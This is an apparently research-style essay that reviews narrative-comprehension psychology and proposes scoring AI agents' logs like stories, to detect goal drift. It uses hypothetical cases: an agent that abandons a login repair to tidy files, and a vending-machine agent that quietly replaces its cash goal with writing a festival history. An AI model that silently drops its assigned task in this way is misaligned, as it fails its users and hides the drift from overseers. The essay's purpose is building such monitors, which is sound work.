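Causal priming does not occur in every kind of story. Waddill's *The mental representation of narrative* compared anecdotes about everyday events with folk tales. With anecdotes, readers verified a sentence faster after a causally related sentence than after one that only referred to the same thing, and direct causes helped more than indirect ones. Neither effect appeared with folk tales. A further experiment produced priming in folk tales, but mainly for sentences central to the theme. The method could therefore detect connections in memory for folk tales,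 but those it found were mainly thematic.

Fletcher and Bloom found no significant differences between their eight stories in how causal structure affected recall, even though one of them, "The Farmer and the Donkey", reads very much like a folk tale. Free recall and priming may depend on different features of memory. Whether or not they do, Waddill's result is a reason not to assume that causal links organise a reader's memory of a text as unusual as an agent's log.

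Similarity of meaning is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen (2005), in *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation*, separated it from causation by pairing each target sentence with four openings. In one set, the target was that Malcolm was carried unconscious to a hospital. The opening was that he collapsed while treating patients (a likely cause, and similar in meaning), that a stray baseball hit him on the head (a likely cause, but dissimilar), that he was a family doctor (a weak cause, but similar), or that he had a great seat at a baseball game (neither). They checked the similarity of the sentences with a statistical model that learns word meanings from the contexts in which words occur.

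The 52 students read the target faster after a likely cause, at 384 milliseconds per syllable compared with 479 otherwise, while similarity in meaning had no reliable effect on speed. For recall, either a likely cause or a similar meaning helped, and having both added almost nothing. When given the opening as a cue, students recalled about 80% of the targets if the opening was a likely cause, similar in meaning, or both, and 59% if it was neither.

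With longer historical texts, both kinds of connection predicted which pairs of sentences the students would recall, although the causal effect narrowly missed significance in one of the two analyses. Lee and Chen found that similarity of meaning correlated with recall of their films at 0.20, and that each kind of centrality predicted recall after they controlled for the other. Causal links therefore make their own contribution, but predicting recall well does not by itself show that causation is responsible.

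This matters for agents because a distracted agent often stays on topic. In the login example, agent D's tidying involves the same files and many of the same words as the repair it abandoned, so the tidying would look closely connected to the goal if judged by similarity of meaning.

### Validity for readers and validity for actors

Psychologists call a score valid for a particular use if there is evidence that it measures what that use requires. The causal scores have reasonable validity for readers, since they predict what people recall, how fast people read and retrieve it, and what they consider important. Using the scores on agents requires validity for actors, which none of these experiments tested. That would take evidence that the scores distinguish a protagonist who keeps to one goal from one who does not.

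Most of these experiments could not have tested whether the scores detect a protagonist whose goals are inconsistent. In all eight of Fletcher and Bloom's stories, every subgoal served a single main goal, directly or through other subgoals, so every protagonist was consistent. The experiments also compared events within a text rather than whole texts. Lee and Chen rescaled their centrality scores within each film, which removes any difference between films in the overall level of connection. Evidence that well-connected events are memorable does not show that a story with a higher average score has a more consistent protagonist.

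How well the scores predict recall also depends on the audience. *Children's and adults' memory for television stories* compared what four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults recalled of the same *Sesame Street* stories, and found that the influence of structural properties, including the number of causal links, changed with age.

Causal links in a story may be better evidence about the storyteller than about the protagonist. Van den Broek and colleagues asked 60 students to finish short narratives, some of which ended one sentence after the latest event on the causal chain. For those narratives, 84% of the continuations still followed causally from that event. Writers try to keep the chain going, and they can do so even for a character with no lasting purpose.

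Readers might remember a story about such a character very well. The story would also look coherent if the coder counted its ending as the outcome, as agent D's tidying would. To validate the scores for actors, researchers would need stories or logs for which they knew from an independent source whether the protagonist had kept to the goal. They could then check whether the scores differed between protagonists who had kept to the goal and those who had not.

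## How do psychologists score goals, attempts and outcomes?

A causal network treats a goal as just another event. Other methods divide a story into episodes, each built around a character's goal, and record the character's attempts to reach it and the outcomes.

### Story grammars

In the 1970s several psychologists wrote rules for how the parts of a simple story fit together, much as linguists write rules for sentences. Stein (1978), in *How Children Understand Stories*, presents such a story grammar as an attempt to describe the higher-order mental structures behind comprehension. Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson had published one of the best-known grammars the year before. In simplified form, two of its rules are

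$$\begin{aligned}
\text{episode} &\rightarrow \text{beginning} \Rightarrow \text{development} \Rightarrow \text{ending} \\
\text{development} &\rightarrow \text{reaction} \Rightarrow \text{goal} \Rightarrow \text{attempt} \Rightarrow \text{outcome}
\end{aligned}$$

where the single arrow means "consists of" and the double arrow means "causes". An outcome can be a plain event, but it can also be another whole episode, so the grammar can nest one episode inside another.

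Stein and Christine Glenn's 1979 version has slightly different categories. A setting introduces the characters, time and place. An initiating event provokes an internal response, which usually includes a goal. The character makes an attempt to reach the goal, which has a consequence, and then reacts to it. Later researchers mostly call the consequence the outcome. In "The Farmer and the Donkey", the dog's refusal to bark is an initiating event, the farmer's request to the cat is an attempt, and the cat's refusal is the outcome.

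The farmer's goal in that episode, to have the cat scratch the dog, appears only in the request. Fletcher and Bloom counted the request as one of the story's four goals, but a coder using a story grammar would more naturally call it an attempt and infer the goal. Many lines in an agent's log, such as a command to search for the word "login", are likewise attempts with no stated goal.

### From episodes to goal hierarchies

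To judge whether a character is consistent over a long story, a coder has to know how the episodes relate to each other. Later researchers joined episodes into goal hierarchies, in which a character adopts each subgoal to reach the goal above it. According to *When all children comprehend* (Burris and Brown, 2014), a review of research on how children understand stories, subgoals arise when the main goal requires a preliminary step, or when an attempt at it fails and the character tries another way. In the picture book *Frog, Where Are You?*, a boy wants to find his lost frog, so he adopts the subgoals of looking in his boot, outside and in the woods.

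Fletcher and Bloom used eight stories, each with four goals arranged in one of four hierarchies. In the "deep" hierarchy, which the donkey story has, each subgoal serves the goal before it. In the "shallow" hierarchy, three subgoals all directly serve the main goal.

Two stories can contain nearly the same actions but have different hierarchies. Soyoung Suh and Tom Trabasso showed this in 1993 with pairs of stories, such as the pair about Betty summarised here.

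| | Hierarchical version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | Betty wants to give her mother a birthday present | The same |
| Attempt | She goes to a department store | The same |
| Outcome | Everything is too expensive, and she buys nothing | She buys a purse, and her mother is happy |
| Second goal | After seeing a friend knit, she decides to knit a sweater | The same |
| Attempt | She picks a pattern and follows it | The same |
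| Outcome | She gives the sweater to her mother | She keeps the sweater |

In the hierarchical version, the sweater is a second way of getting a present, so knitting it is a subgoal of the first goal. In the sequential version, Betty has already given her present and knits because she feels like it, so knitting is a separate goal at the same level as the first.

Both versions contain the same sentence about deciding to knit, so a coder who saw only that sentence and the steps after it could not tell whether Betty was still working on the present. Someone who starts reading an agent's log at step 600 has much the same problem.

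### Which goals stay in readers' minds?

Suh and Trabasso tested whether readers notice the difference. Readers who thought aloud referred back to Betty's wish for a present more often when the trip to the store had failed. In a separate task, readers quickly judged whether a test phrase had occurred in the story, and they recognised the first goal faster in the hierarchical version. Readers apparently keep an unmet goal more available in memory than one the character has reached.

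That left open what happens to a goal once a character reaches it. Mark Lutz and Gabriel Radvansky, in *The Fate of Completed Goal Information in Narrative Comprehension* (1997), compared failed goals, completed goals and corresponding neutral information. Completed goals were less available than failed ones but more available than the neutral information, so readers lower the priority of a finished goal without discarding it.

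Readers may need a completed goal again later in a story. In the stories used in *Representation of Complex Goal Structures in Narrative Comprehension*, characters pursued one subgoal and then another. If the first subgoal had succeeded, readers slowed down at a point in the text that concerned only the second, and they recognised a word that stood for the first more quickly. The researchers conclude that readers had brought the completed subgoal back to mind to consolidate it with the new one.

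This result bears on a debate about how readers keep track of goals. Constructionists think readers actively look for explanations of what characters do, while proponents of the memory-based view think the words on the page automatically remind readers of earlier passages that resemble them. The passage about the second subgoal shared neither wording nor meaning with the first, so resemblance could hardly have reminded readers of the first. The researchers therefore favour the constructionist view over a strong version of the memory-based one.

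Other experiments suggest a simpler process. *Accessibility of Information About Goals During the Processing of Narrative Texts* (1993) compared several accounts of what readers do. Its results suggested that readers retrieve a character's goal when the character achieves it, by a simple inference like the one that connects a pronoun to a name, rather than holding the goal in memory from the moment the character adopts it. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that readers slow down when a character reaches a goal that had dropped out of short-term memory.

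Readers also retrieve a character's goal when the character acts against it. *Connecting Goals and Actions During Reading* (Huitema, Dopkins and colleagues, 1993) reports three experiments in which people read about a character's goal, then other material that pushed the goal into the background, and then an action. Reading about the action could reactivate the goal, and people read a line more slowly when the action in it was inconsistent with the goal.

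Of all the reading experiments, this comes closest to what a monitor of AI agents would have to do, because the readers detected a protagonist acting against an earlier goal. But nobody calculated a score from the text that would detect the same inconsistency. Readers might also pass over agent D's tidying in the login example without slowing down, because it doesn't help repair the login but doesn't conflict with that goal either.

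### Does a goal's level matter apart from its causes?

Readers usually find a main goal more important than a subgoal, as we would expect if goals organise a story, but main goals also tend to have more causal links. In both versions, Betty's wish for a present leads to the trip to the store. In the hierarchical version it also leads to the knitting and the final gift, while in the sequential version its effects end with the purse.

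Van den Broek and Trabasso separated the effects of a goal's level in the hierarchy from those of its causal role. They wrote versions of a story in which the same goal statement was at a higher or lower level, and recorded whether each statement was on the causal chain and how many direct links it had. Moving a goal to a lower level made readers less likely to include it in a summary only if the move also changed whether the goal was on the chain or how many links it had.

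So once a coder has drawn the causal network, adding the goal hierarchy doesn't help predict summaries. The hierarchy is still useful for judging agents, because an event can strongly affect a run's outcome without serving the agent's goal. If agent D's tidying deleted a file and caused the login test to fail, the tidying would be on the causal chain to the final outcome and would belong in any good summary. The hierarchy would still show that the tidying served a different goal.

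### Scoring children's stories with MAIN

The most widely used scheme for scoring goals, attempts and outcomes is probably the Multilingual Assessment Instrument for Narratives, or MAIN, which linguists launched in 2012 to assess children aged 3 to 10. It now has 92 language versions. It consists of four picture stories, each with six pictures and three episodes. The child tells a story from the pictures or retells it after hearing it.

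Bohnacker and Gagarina (2020), in *Introduction to MAIN–Revised*, explain the main score, called story structure. The child earns one point for mentioning the time and one for the place. Each episode then offers five more points, one for each of its components. In the story about a mother bird, Antonijevic, Colleran and colleagues (2022), in *Online assessment of narrative macrostructure in adult Irish-English multilinguals*, illustrate the five like this:

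- an internal state that starts the episode (the mother sees that her babies are hungry)
- a goal (she wants to catch worms)
- an attempt (she looks for food)
- an outcome (she feeds the babies)
- an internal state in reaction (the babies are happy)

The maximum is therefore 2 + 3 × 5 = 17.

A second score, structural complexity, depends on which components occur together. *Story telling in bilingual Urdu−Cantonese ethnic minority children* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels, from highest to lowest. A complete episode has a goal, an attempt and an outcome. An incomplete episode has a goal but lacks the attempt, the outcome or both. A sequence has an attempt and an outcome but no goal. The lowest level consists of isolated statements. The ranking is based on the idea that stories are mainly about goal-directed action, so a sequence with no stated goal ranks low however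 much happens in it.

Suppose a child looks at the pictures for the cat story and says:

*One day a cat was in a field. It saw a butterfly. It wanted to catch it, so it jumped, but it fell in a bush. A boy's ball was in the water. He reached for it with his fishing rod and got it out, and he was happy. The cat wanted his fish, and it ate them.*

The first sentence earns both setting points. The episodes score as follows.

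| Episode | Starting state | Goal | Attempt | Outcome | Reaction | Points | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and butterfly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Complete episode |
| Boy and ball | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Sequence without a goal |
| Cat and fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Incomplete episode |

The total is 11 out of 17. The boy's episode earns more points than the episode with the fish but ranks lower in complexity, because the child never says what the boy wanted. The child must state the goal to get credit for it, even though anyone who sees a boy reach for a ball with a fishing rod knows what he wants.

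A low score is weak evidence that the storyteller failed to understand the characters' goals. Antonijevic and colleagues cite a study in which German-, Russian- and Swedish-speaking adults averaged only 11 to 12 points. The pictures show attempts and outcomes, but the narrator has to infer goals and feelings, and adults often don't mention them. An agent that writes little between its commands would lose points in the same way, even if it kept track of its task throughout.

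A high score can also come from fluency. Chan and colleagues tested 24 bilingual children, averaging about nine years old, and found that those who used a wider range of words scored higher for story structure in both languages. Vocabulary also predicted complexity in both languages, at or near statistical significance. If this carries over to agents, one that writes long and varied explanations might outscore a terse one whose actions serve the goal just as well.

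### How coders reach high agreement

In *Left-behind experience and language proficiency predict narrative abilities in the home language*, a study of Kam-speaking children in China, a second coder scored 20% of the stories and agreed with the first on 97% of the coding. If coders mark a component as present about half the time, the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.94, compared with roughly 0.63 for causal links between neighbouring sentences.

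MAIN's coders have a much easier job, because they know beforehand which three episodes to look for and have scoring sheets that list correct and incorrect answers. Bohnacker and Gagarina revised these sheets using more than 2,500 transcribed stories and about 24,000 answers to comprehension questions, all about the same four sets of pictures. No such sheets could exist for an agent's log, where the coder has to find the episodes before scoring them.

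Even short stories can be hard to score when the speakers are less predictable. Patael, Peretz and colleagues (2026) work with people who have had brain injuries. In *Toward Automated Narrative Macro-Structure Scoring*, they describe expert scoring of these speakers' stories as slow and prone to disagreement between raters. They are developing a system in which several language models score the stories.

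### Abandoned goals

MAIN gives no points for consistency from one episode to the next. In the sample story, the cat gives up on the butterfly and later goes after the fish. The child loses no points for saying so, and shouldn't, because the pictures show it. An attempt doesn't have to succeed either, since falling into a bush earns the same outcome point as catching the butterfly would. Under this scoring, agent D could earn full marks for an episode in which it wanted to tidy a file, tidied it and was satisfied.

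Some story comprehension research uses more informative labels for outcomes. Burris and Brown list four: successful, unsuccessful, reinstated and abandoned. In the login example, agent C's goal was unsuccessful and agent D's was abandoned. If D had gone back to the login, its goal would presumably count as reinstated.

A coder can be sure a goal is "abandoned" only when the story ends or the character openly gives up, because a character who has turned to something else may still return to the goal. Someone who wants to stop an agent that has drifted can't wait for the run to end, and an agent that has lost track of its goal is unlikely to say so.

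The complexity scores don't help much here, because an episode can be incomplete for different reasons. The character may have given up, or the narrator may have forgotten to say what happened. Researchers also disagree about how many points an incomplete episode should get. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier scoring schemes, one of which gives 2 out of 3 points to a goal that nobody acts on, while the other would apparently give it 0.

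### Changed goals

When a character adopts a new goal, the coder has to decide whether it is a subgoal of the old one. The necessity test helps the coder decide this in Betty's story. If Betty had no longer wanted a present, she would not have decided to knit the sweater in the hierarchical version, but she still would have in the sequential version.

The same test is misleading for agent D. D opened the messy file only because it was looking for the login fault, so the repair goal was necessary for the tidying. But the link is only enabling, because the search gave D the opportunity to tidy and the tidying did nothing for the repair. A goal hierarchy should therefore accept only motivational links, even though the type of link makes no difference to a causal count.

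A character can also keep pursuing a goal that has already been achieved. *Readers' Responses When Characters Act on Completed Goals* distinguishes whether a goal is complete from whether the character thinks it is, and suggests that readers use both to make sense of actions. An agent might repeat a finished repair because the summary it resumed from omitted the repair. A coder using a story grammar would record a second complete episode. A coder who also tracked what the agent could know would see that the agent wasted work but didn't change its goal.

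### Conflicting goals

A story grammar works best with one character at a time. *Analysis of Interacting Plans* argues that a full account of a story needs the characters' plans as well as a grammar, and that these plans are beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' plans. Its example is a children's tale about a fox and a rooster with conflicting plans. Characters in conflict may hide their real plans or try to deceive each other, so a coder who took every stated goal at face value would get the story wrong.

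One solution is to draw a separate causal network for each character, from that character's perspective, and let the networks interact. *The Development of Goal Plans of Action* (1992) did this with a picture story told by adults and by children aged 3, 4, 5 and 9. The same approach could separate the user's goals from those of an agent, or of several agents that work together. Scorers would still have to identify each character's goals, and the agent's own statements are an obvious source but may not be reliable.

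Conflicts between a single character's goals fit a tree less well. In a tree, each subgoal has one goal above it, but an agent may have to repair the login without changing anything that other programs depend on. A step that serves one of these aims can damage the other, and the tree can't show that. According to Burris and Brown, there is little research on how competing goals, abandoned goals or several main goals affect comprehension.

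## What do situation models add to causal links?

A coder can draw every causal link in a story and place every subgoal under the goal it serves without recording where the characters are or which facts still hold. Readers keep track of at least some of this information in what psychologists call a situation model, a mental representation of the state of affairs a text describes, as distinct from its wording.

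*Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) uses a 1972 experiment to illustrate that people can remember the scene a sentence describes but forget its wording. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. A fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same scene. When the turtles rested beside the log instead, people rarely made this mistake, although the wording differed by the same one pronoun.

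A text can also connect each sentence to the one before without describing any situation. Zwaan and Radvansky quote an invented passage with local coherence but no global coherence, in which two Danish fishmongers fight, one of them has a cousin in prison, he once lived in Italy, his wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked.

### The event-indexing model

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995), in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, proposed that readers file each event in a story under five headings: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality (the goal an action serves). Two events can share anything from none of these dimensions to all five. If I_d(i, j) is 1 when events i and j share dimension d, and 0 otherwise, the overlap between them is

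$$s_{ij} = \sum_{d=1}^{5} I_d(i, j)$$

The event-indexing model predicts that an event is easier to process the more dimensions it shares with the reader's current situation model. It also predicts that two events are more strongly connected in memory the more dimensions they share with each other.

To test the second prediction, Zwaan, Langston and Graesser asked readers to group verbs from a story that belonged together. The likelihood that readers grouped two verbs rose almost linearly with the number of dimensions the events shared. Each of the five dimensions also had its own effect, beyond those of the text's wording and ordinary associations between the verbs. Space and time therefore help predict how readers organise a story, even after accounting for causes and goals.

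The number of shared dimensions does not fully explain how closely readers group verbs, however. In *Events shape long-term memory for story information*, Smith, Kurby and Bailey (2023) found that readers who had understood a story placed verbs from the same event closer together, even after the researchers controlled for shared dimensions.

### Coding a passage

The first four sentences below adapt an example from Zwaan and Radvansky, and the fifth is added to break every connection. Each event is compared with the previous one on time and space. A cause can be any earlier event that passes the necessity test, and a goal counts as shared if the event relates to something the protagonist still wants.

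| Sentence | Time | Space | Protagonist | Cause | Goal | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Peter took the elevator to the fifth floor to ask his professor about a draft. | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. By the elevator he met a classmate, and they talked about football. | same | same | same | linked | not linked | 4 |
| 3. He knocked on the professor's door. | same | same | same | linked | linked | 5 |
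| 4. The professor looked up from her work. | same | same | new | linked | linked | 4 |
| 5. Two days later, in another country, a farmer sold his donkey. | new | new | new | not linked | not linked | 0 |

Some of these codes depend on how finely the coder divides the world. If the coder counts the elevator, the corridor and the office as separate places, the space column shows several changes.

Sentences 2 and 4 both score 4, but sentence 2 is the only one of the two in which Peter does something that doesn't serve his goal. In the login example, agent D's tidying would look like sentence 2 repeated many times, with the same agent working in the same files, no gap in time and plenty of causal links. It would score as highly coherent on a total out of five. A scorer would have to keep the goal column separate to detect drift.

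Sentence 3 is linked by goal to sentence 1, not to the chat about football. Readers tend to keep an unmet goal available in memory, so a short detour has little effect on their comprehension, and a scorer should probably penalize it only lightly.

The event-indexing model can supplement a causal network but can't replace one. Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge that it leaves out the order of events, the direction of causes and the structure of a goal hierarchy. It also weights all five dimensions equally, which they call a relatively simplistic assumption.

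### Which changes do readers notice?

Reading times partly support the first prediction, that an event is harder to take in when it shares less with the current model. Zwaan, Magliano and Graesser found in 1995 that readers slowed down when a sentence jumped forward in time or had no causal connection to earlier events. They slowed down more when both were true of the same sentence.

Even a modest jump in story time can slow readers' recognition of earlier words. In a 1996 experiment by Zwaan, a story set at a reception continued "a moment later", "an hour later" or "a day later". Readers recognised a word from before the jump more slowly after an hour than after a moment, even though the reception would still be going on an hour later. Recognition times after an hour and after a day did not reliably differ.

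The evidence that readers track space is weaker. In *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow, 1990), 40 students memorised the layouts of two buildings and then read stories set in them. They answered questions fastest about objects in the room the character had just entered. But because they had memorised the layouts and some questions asked where the character was, the result shows only that readers can track location when a task calls for it. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, readers seldom build detailed spatial models unless instructed to.

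Readers pay more attention to location when it could have consequences. In one experiment, they recognised the word "pushpin" faster if the pin was somewhere the heroine might step on it, even before she stepped on it. This suggests that anyone scoring a log needs to record an object's location only when some action depends on it.

Reading speed is a noisy measure. Swets and Kurby (2016) list several studies in which readers slowed down at changes in the situation and one in which they sped up at changes of time and place. In *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025) tracked the eye movements of 82 people and found longer fixation times at changes of place and character.

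### Changing one dimension or replacing the whole model

According to the event-indexing model, readers revise only the affected part of their situation model when something in the story changes (incremental updating). According to event segmentation theory, a rival account, people perceive a boundary between events when what happens next becomes hard to predict, and they then discard the old model and build a new one (global updating).

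Bailey and Zacks (2015), in *Situation Model Updating in Young and Older Adults*, illustrate the difference between incremental and global updating with a character named Elvira, who has a beehive hairdo and is watching films in a basement. She goes up to the kitchen for a glass of milk. Under incremental updating, only the basement becomes harder to recall, while under global updating the hairdo becomes harder to recall too.

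They tested this on 37 young and 37 older adults, who read eight stories of about 100 sentences each. From time to time, a phrase describing a character or a place appeared, and the reader had to say whether it had occurred in a recent sentence. The sentence just before the phrase changed the place, the characters or neither. The table gives response times in standardised units, adjusted for phrase length. Higher numbers mean slower responses.

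| | Nothing changed | The other dimension changed | The tested dimension changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental updating predicts | fast | fast | slow |
| Global updating predicts | fast | slow | slow |
| Older adults | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Young adults | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The older adults' results fit the global pattern, with statistically significant differences. The young adults' averages look incremental, but their differences were not significant. Bailey and Zacks suggest that older people may build a new situation model to compensate for weaker working memory.

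A think-aloud study described by Zacks, Bailey and Kurby (2018), in *Global and Incremental Updating of Event Representations in Discourse*, gives better evidence that the same readers both update single dimensions of a situation model and rebuild the whole model. Readers reported their thoughts during a story and afterwards marked where one event ended and another began. They mentioned a dimension more often when it had just changed, which either kind of updating can explain. At event boundaries they also mentioned dimensions that had not changed, as people would if they were rebuilding the whole model.

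That result suggested that updating is incremental within an event and global at its boundary. *The Influence of Event Boundaries on Working Memory Updating* (Su, Cohn and colleagues, March 2026) reported inconclusive data that tended towards this pattern. A month later, *Update Mechanisms in Event Models* (Su, 2026) reported the reverse in two experiments, with global updating within events and incremental updating across boundaries. Su proposes that readers can easily rebuild what they discard while the surroundings stay the same, but have to preserve what they will need when the scene changes. This explanation still needs to be tested, because Su had predicted the opposite result. *Events in the stream of behavior* (Smith, Zacks and Reagh, 2025) concludes that there is evidence for both mechanisms, and when each one operates remains open.

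Someone scoring a log doesn't have to settle this, because a written record can keep every dimension indefinitely. But the agent's context is compacted, which resembles global updating except that the harness triggers it when the text gets too long, whether or not an event has ended. Compaction can remove facts that haven't changed, such as a file's location, along with facts that have.

### Mary's cheeseburger

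Readers who maintain a situation model should have trouble with a sentence that contradicts it. In 1993 Albrecht and O'Brien tested this with a story about Mary, who is a strict vegetarian in one version and loves junk food in another. A few sentences later she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers took longer to read about the order when Mary was a vegetarian. *Learning from texts* explains that this slowing shows the earlier information was active when they reached the later sentence. De Langis and colleagues used the same kind of contradiction to test language models.

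Readers may slow down without noticing anything wrong. *Validation of illustrated texts* describes an experiment in which Singer and colleagues asked readers to judge whether each sentence of a short story was consistent. The readers missed nearly half of the inconsistent sentences. If people miss this many in a short story when they are looking for them, they will also miss many contradictions when labeling a log of hundreds of steps.

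A reader can also revise the model instead of rejecting the sentence. *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?* treats the meat-eating vegetarian as a case where the reader has to change the existing model to fit the new fact, perhaps by inferring that Mary has changed her mind. Similarly, an agent that acts against its original instructions may have received new ones, so a contradiction is a reason to look for an explanation before calling it drift.

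Researchers disagree about what causes the slowing. One explanation, the "here-and-now" view, is that readers compare each sentence with their up-to-date model of the situation. Another, the memory-based view from the debate about goals, is that the cheeseburger simply reminds readers of the earlier passage.

The two views make different predictions when a story says that Mary used to be a vegetarian but now eats meat, and then mentions her cheeseburger. On the here-and-now view, the cheeseburger should cause no trouble because it fits the current situation. On the memory-based view, the word "cheeseburger" may still remind the reader of the old fact and slow them down. O'Brien, Albrecht and colleagues reported this kind of slowing in 1998. Zwaan and Madden argued in 2004 that the slowing came from flaws in the texts, and their own experiments supported the here-and-now view. Later work has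 also tended to support that view, but it hasn't ruled out the memory-based one.

*Knowledge revision processes during reading* describes a more recent theory, the resonance-integration-validation model, which combines reminding with checking. A sentence first activates related information in the reader's memory, including outdated information. The reader then connects this information with the sentence and checks whether the two are consistent. All three steps are automatic. Readers can still make mistakes, because they can check the sentence only against the information that was activated. Richter and Singer (2017) note that readers often fail to update their understanding even when they should.

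A program that checks a log by searching for earlier passages with similar words would have the same weakness that people have, according to the memory-based view. It could retrieve an outdated statement about a file and report that a correct later action contradicts it. To avoid this, the program would need to track which statement is current.

### What a causal network leaves out

Bower and Morrow give a simple example of spatial incoherence. If a story says that Oak Street is north of Bill, he can't later get there directly by walking south. His wish to reach Oak Street explains the walk, so the causal link is sound, but his direction contradicts the locations given in the story.

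An agent can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it reads the login settings at step 20, moves them to a new folder at step 50, and at step 300 edits an old copy it left behind. The edit passes the necessity test for a causal link from step 20, because the agent would not have made it without the information it read then. The edit also has a motivational link from the goal of repairing the login. A causal network would therefore show a well-connected step, with nothing to mark the information from step 20 as out of date.

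Counting shared dimensions would not catch the mistake either, because the edit has the same agent and goal as the steps around it. The scorer has to record the value of each dimension as well as whether it changed. In this case, the settings are in the old folder until step 50 and in the new one afterwards. A second record would hold what the agent's text implies about where the settings are. If the two records differ, the agent is acting on an outdated belief. Zwaan, Langston and Graesser did not test this kind of comparison.

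The same two records would also reveal mistakes about whether something has happened, such as repeating a finished repair or skipping a planned test. In a causal network, the repeated repair would still have a valid link from the goal, and the skipped test would not appear.

An agent with a stale belief can still be pursuing its original goal, like the agent that edits the wrong copy. Agent D may know where every file is but have stopped working on the repair.

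## How could an agent's log be scored like a story?

The illustrative procedure below scores an agent's log like a story by combining causal networks, goal hierarchies and a record of facts. There is no established procedure for this, and nobody has tested this one on real runs.

### A scoring procedure

1. Divide the log into events. An event can be an instruction, a decision, an action or an observation.
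2. Draw an arrow from one event to a later one if the pair passes the necessity test. Record only direct links, and label each by type.
3. Build the goal hierarchy. The user's instruction stays at the top throughout, and each subgoal goes under the goal the agent adopted it to reach. A goal that the agent adopted for some other reason starts a separate tree.
4. Attach each action to a goal. An action serves the assigned goal if a path made only of motivational links leads from that goal, through any subgoals, to the action.
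5. List the facts that each decision or action relies on. Check that an earlier event established each one and that nothing has changed it since.
6. Compute the scores.

For a log with n events and ℓ links, four scores cover these steps:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{2\ell}{n} \qquad R = \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n} \qquad G = \frac{a_{\text{goal}}}{a} \qquad F = \frac{f_{\text{current}}}{f}$$

The first is mean connectivity, which includes the 2 because every link connects two events. R is the outcome share, the proportion of events connected to the final outcome by a path of arrows leading to it, counting the outcome itself. G is goal support, the proportion of actions that serve the assigned goal. F is the proportion of facts the agent relies on that are established and still true when it uses them.

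### A run with a detour

Suppose an agent manages a drinks machine and its log contains 12 events.

| Event | Direct causes | Links in and out | Leads to the outcome? | Action that serves the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user tells it to maximise cash | none | 1 | yes | – |
| 2. It finds the drinks sold out | none | 1 | yes | – |
| 3. It decides to restock | 1, 2 | 5 | yes | – |
| 4. It asks a supplier for a price | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
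| 5. It gets a quote | 4 | 2 | yes | – |
| 6. It orders drinks | 3, 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 7. It reads about a local festival | none | 1 | no | no |
| 8. It writes a history of the festival | 7 | 1 | no | no |
| 9. The delivery arrives | 6 | 2 | yes | – |
| 10. It stocks the machine | 3, 9 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 11. The drinks sell | 10 | 2 | yes | – |
| 12. Cash rises | 11 | 1 | yes | – |

The decision to restock has a motivational link to each of the three actions that carry it out, even though the delivery comes between the order and the stocking. The instruction has no direct link to the rise in cash, because an agent can never finish maximising something, so no event fulfils the goal.

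The 12 links give a mean connectivity of 2.0. Ten of the 12 events lead to the outcome, so R is 0.83. Three of the five actions serve the goal, so G is 0.6.

The chain share used for the donkey story would be lower, at 0.75, because it counts only events on a path from the opening, and nothing connects the instruction to the discovery that the drinks have sold out. The outcome share seems the better choice for logs because agents constantly react to facts that their instructions didn't cause, and a run's competence often depends on these reactions.

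Three steps in this log clearly rely on facts. The decision to restock relies on the machine being empty, the order on the quote, and the stocking on the delivery. All three facts are current, so F is 1. If the supplier had raised its price after giving the quote and the agent had ordered without noticing, F would fall to 0.67 and the other scores would stay the same.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) call errors of this kind task-state contamination. In the runs they analysed, agents accepted unsupported assumptions as facts, kept plans that new evidence had contradicted, or mistook partial progress for completion. These errors stayed in the history, and later steps that looked sensible built on them.

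Software might do some of this checking. *Shadow-Loom* (Wilmot, 2026) uses language models to turn a story into a graph of events, beliefs and causes. When the system writes new text, it checks for "miracle steps", which are changes in the story world that its plan for the text doesn't permit. A similar check could flag anything an agent treats as true that no event in its log established. Wilmot presents the system as a research artefact and has not benchmarked it.

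### A run in which the goal changes

In a second log, the same agent starts with the same instruction, and each event follows from the one before.

| Event | Direct causes | Action that serves the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user tells it to maximise cash | none | – |
| 2. It decides to find more customers | 1 | – |
| 3. It searches for local events | 2 | yes |
| 4. It finds a festival listed | 3 | – |
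| 5. It opens the festival's web page | 2, 4 | yes |
| 6. It learns that nobody has written the festival's history | 5 | – |
| 7. It decides that the town ought to have one | 6 | – |
| 8. It asks the library for old newspapers | 7 | no |
| 9. The newspapers arrive | 8 | – |
| 10. It writes the history | 7, 9 | no |
| 11. It pins the history up beside the machine | 7, 10 | no |
| 12. People who stop to read it buy drinks, and cash rises | 11 | – |

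The agent never says that it has given up on making money. It simply stops mentioning it after event 5.

| Score | Run with a detour | Run with a replaced goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean connectivity | 2.0 | 2.33 |
| Outcome share | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Current facts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Goal support | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both causal scores are higher for the run that drifted. Choosing the right outcome doesn't help, because cash does rise, by luck, and every event contributed to the rise. Goal support falls because it depends on the type of link. An unbroken causal path runs from the instruction to the pinned-up history, but the link from event 6 to event 7 is psychological. Learning that the history didn't exist prompted a new wish, which did nothing for the old goal.

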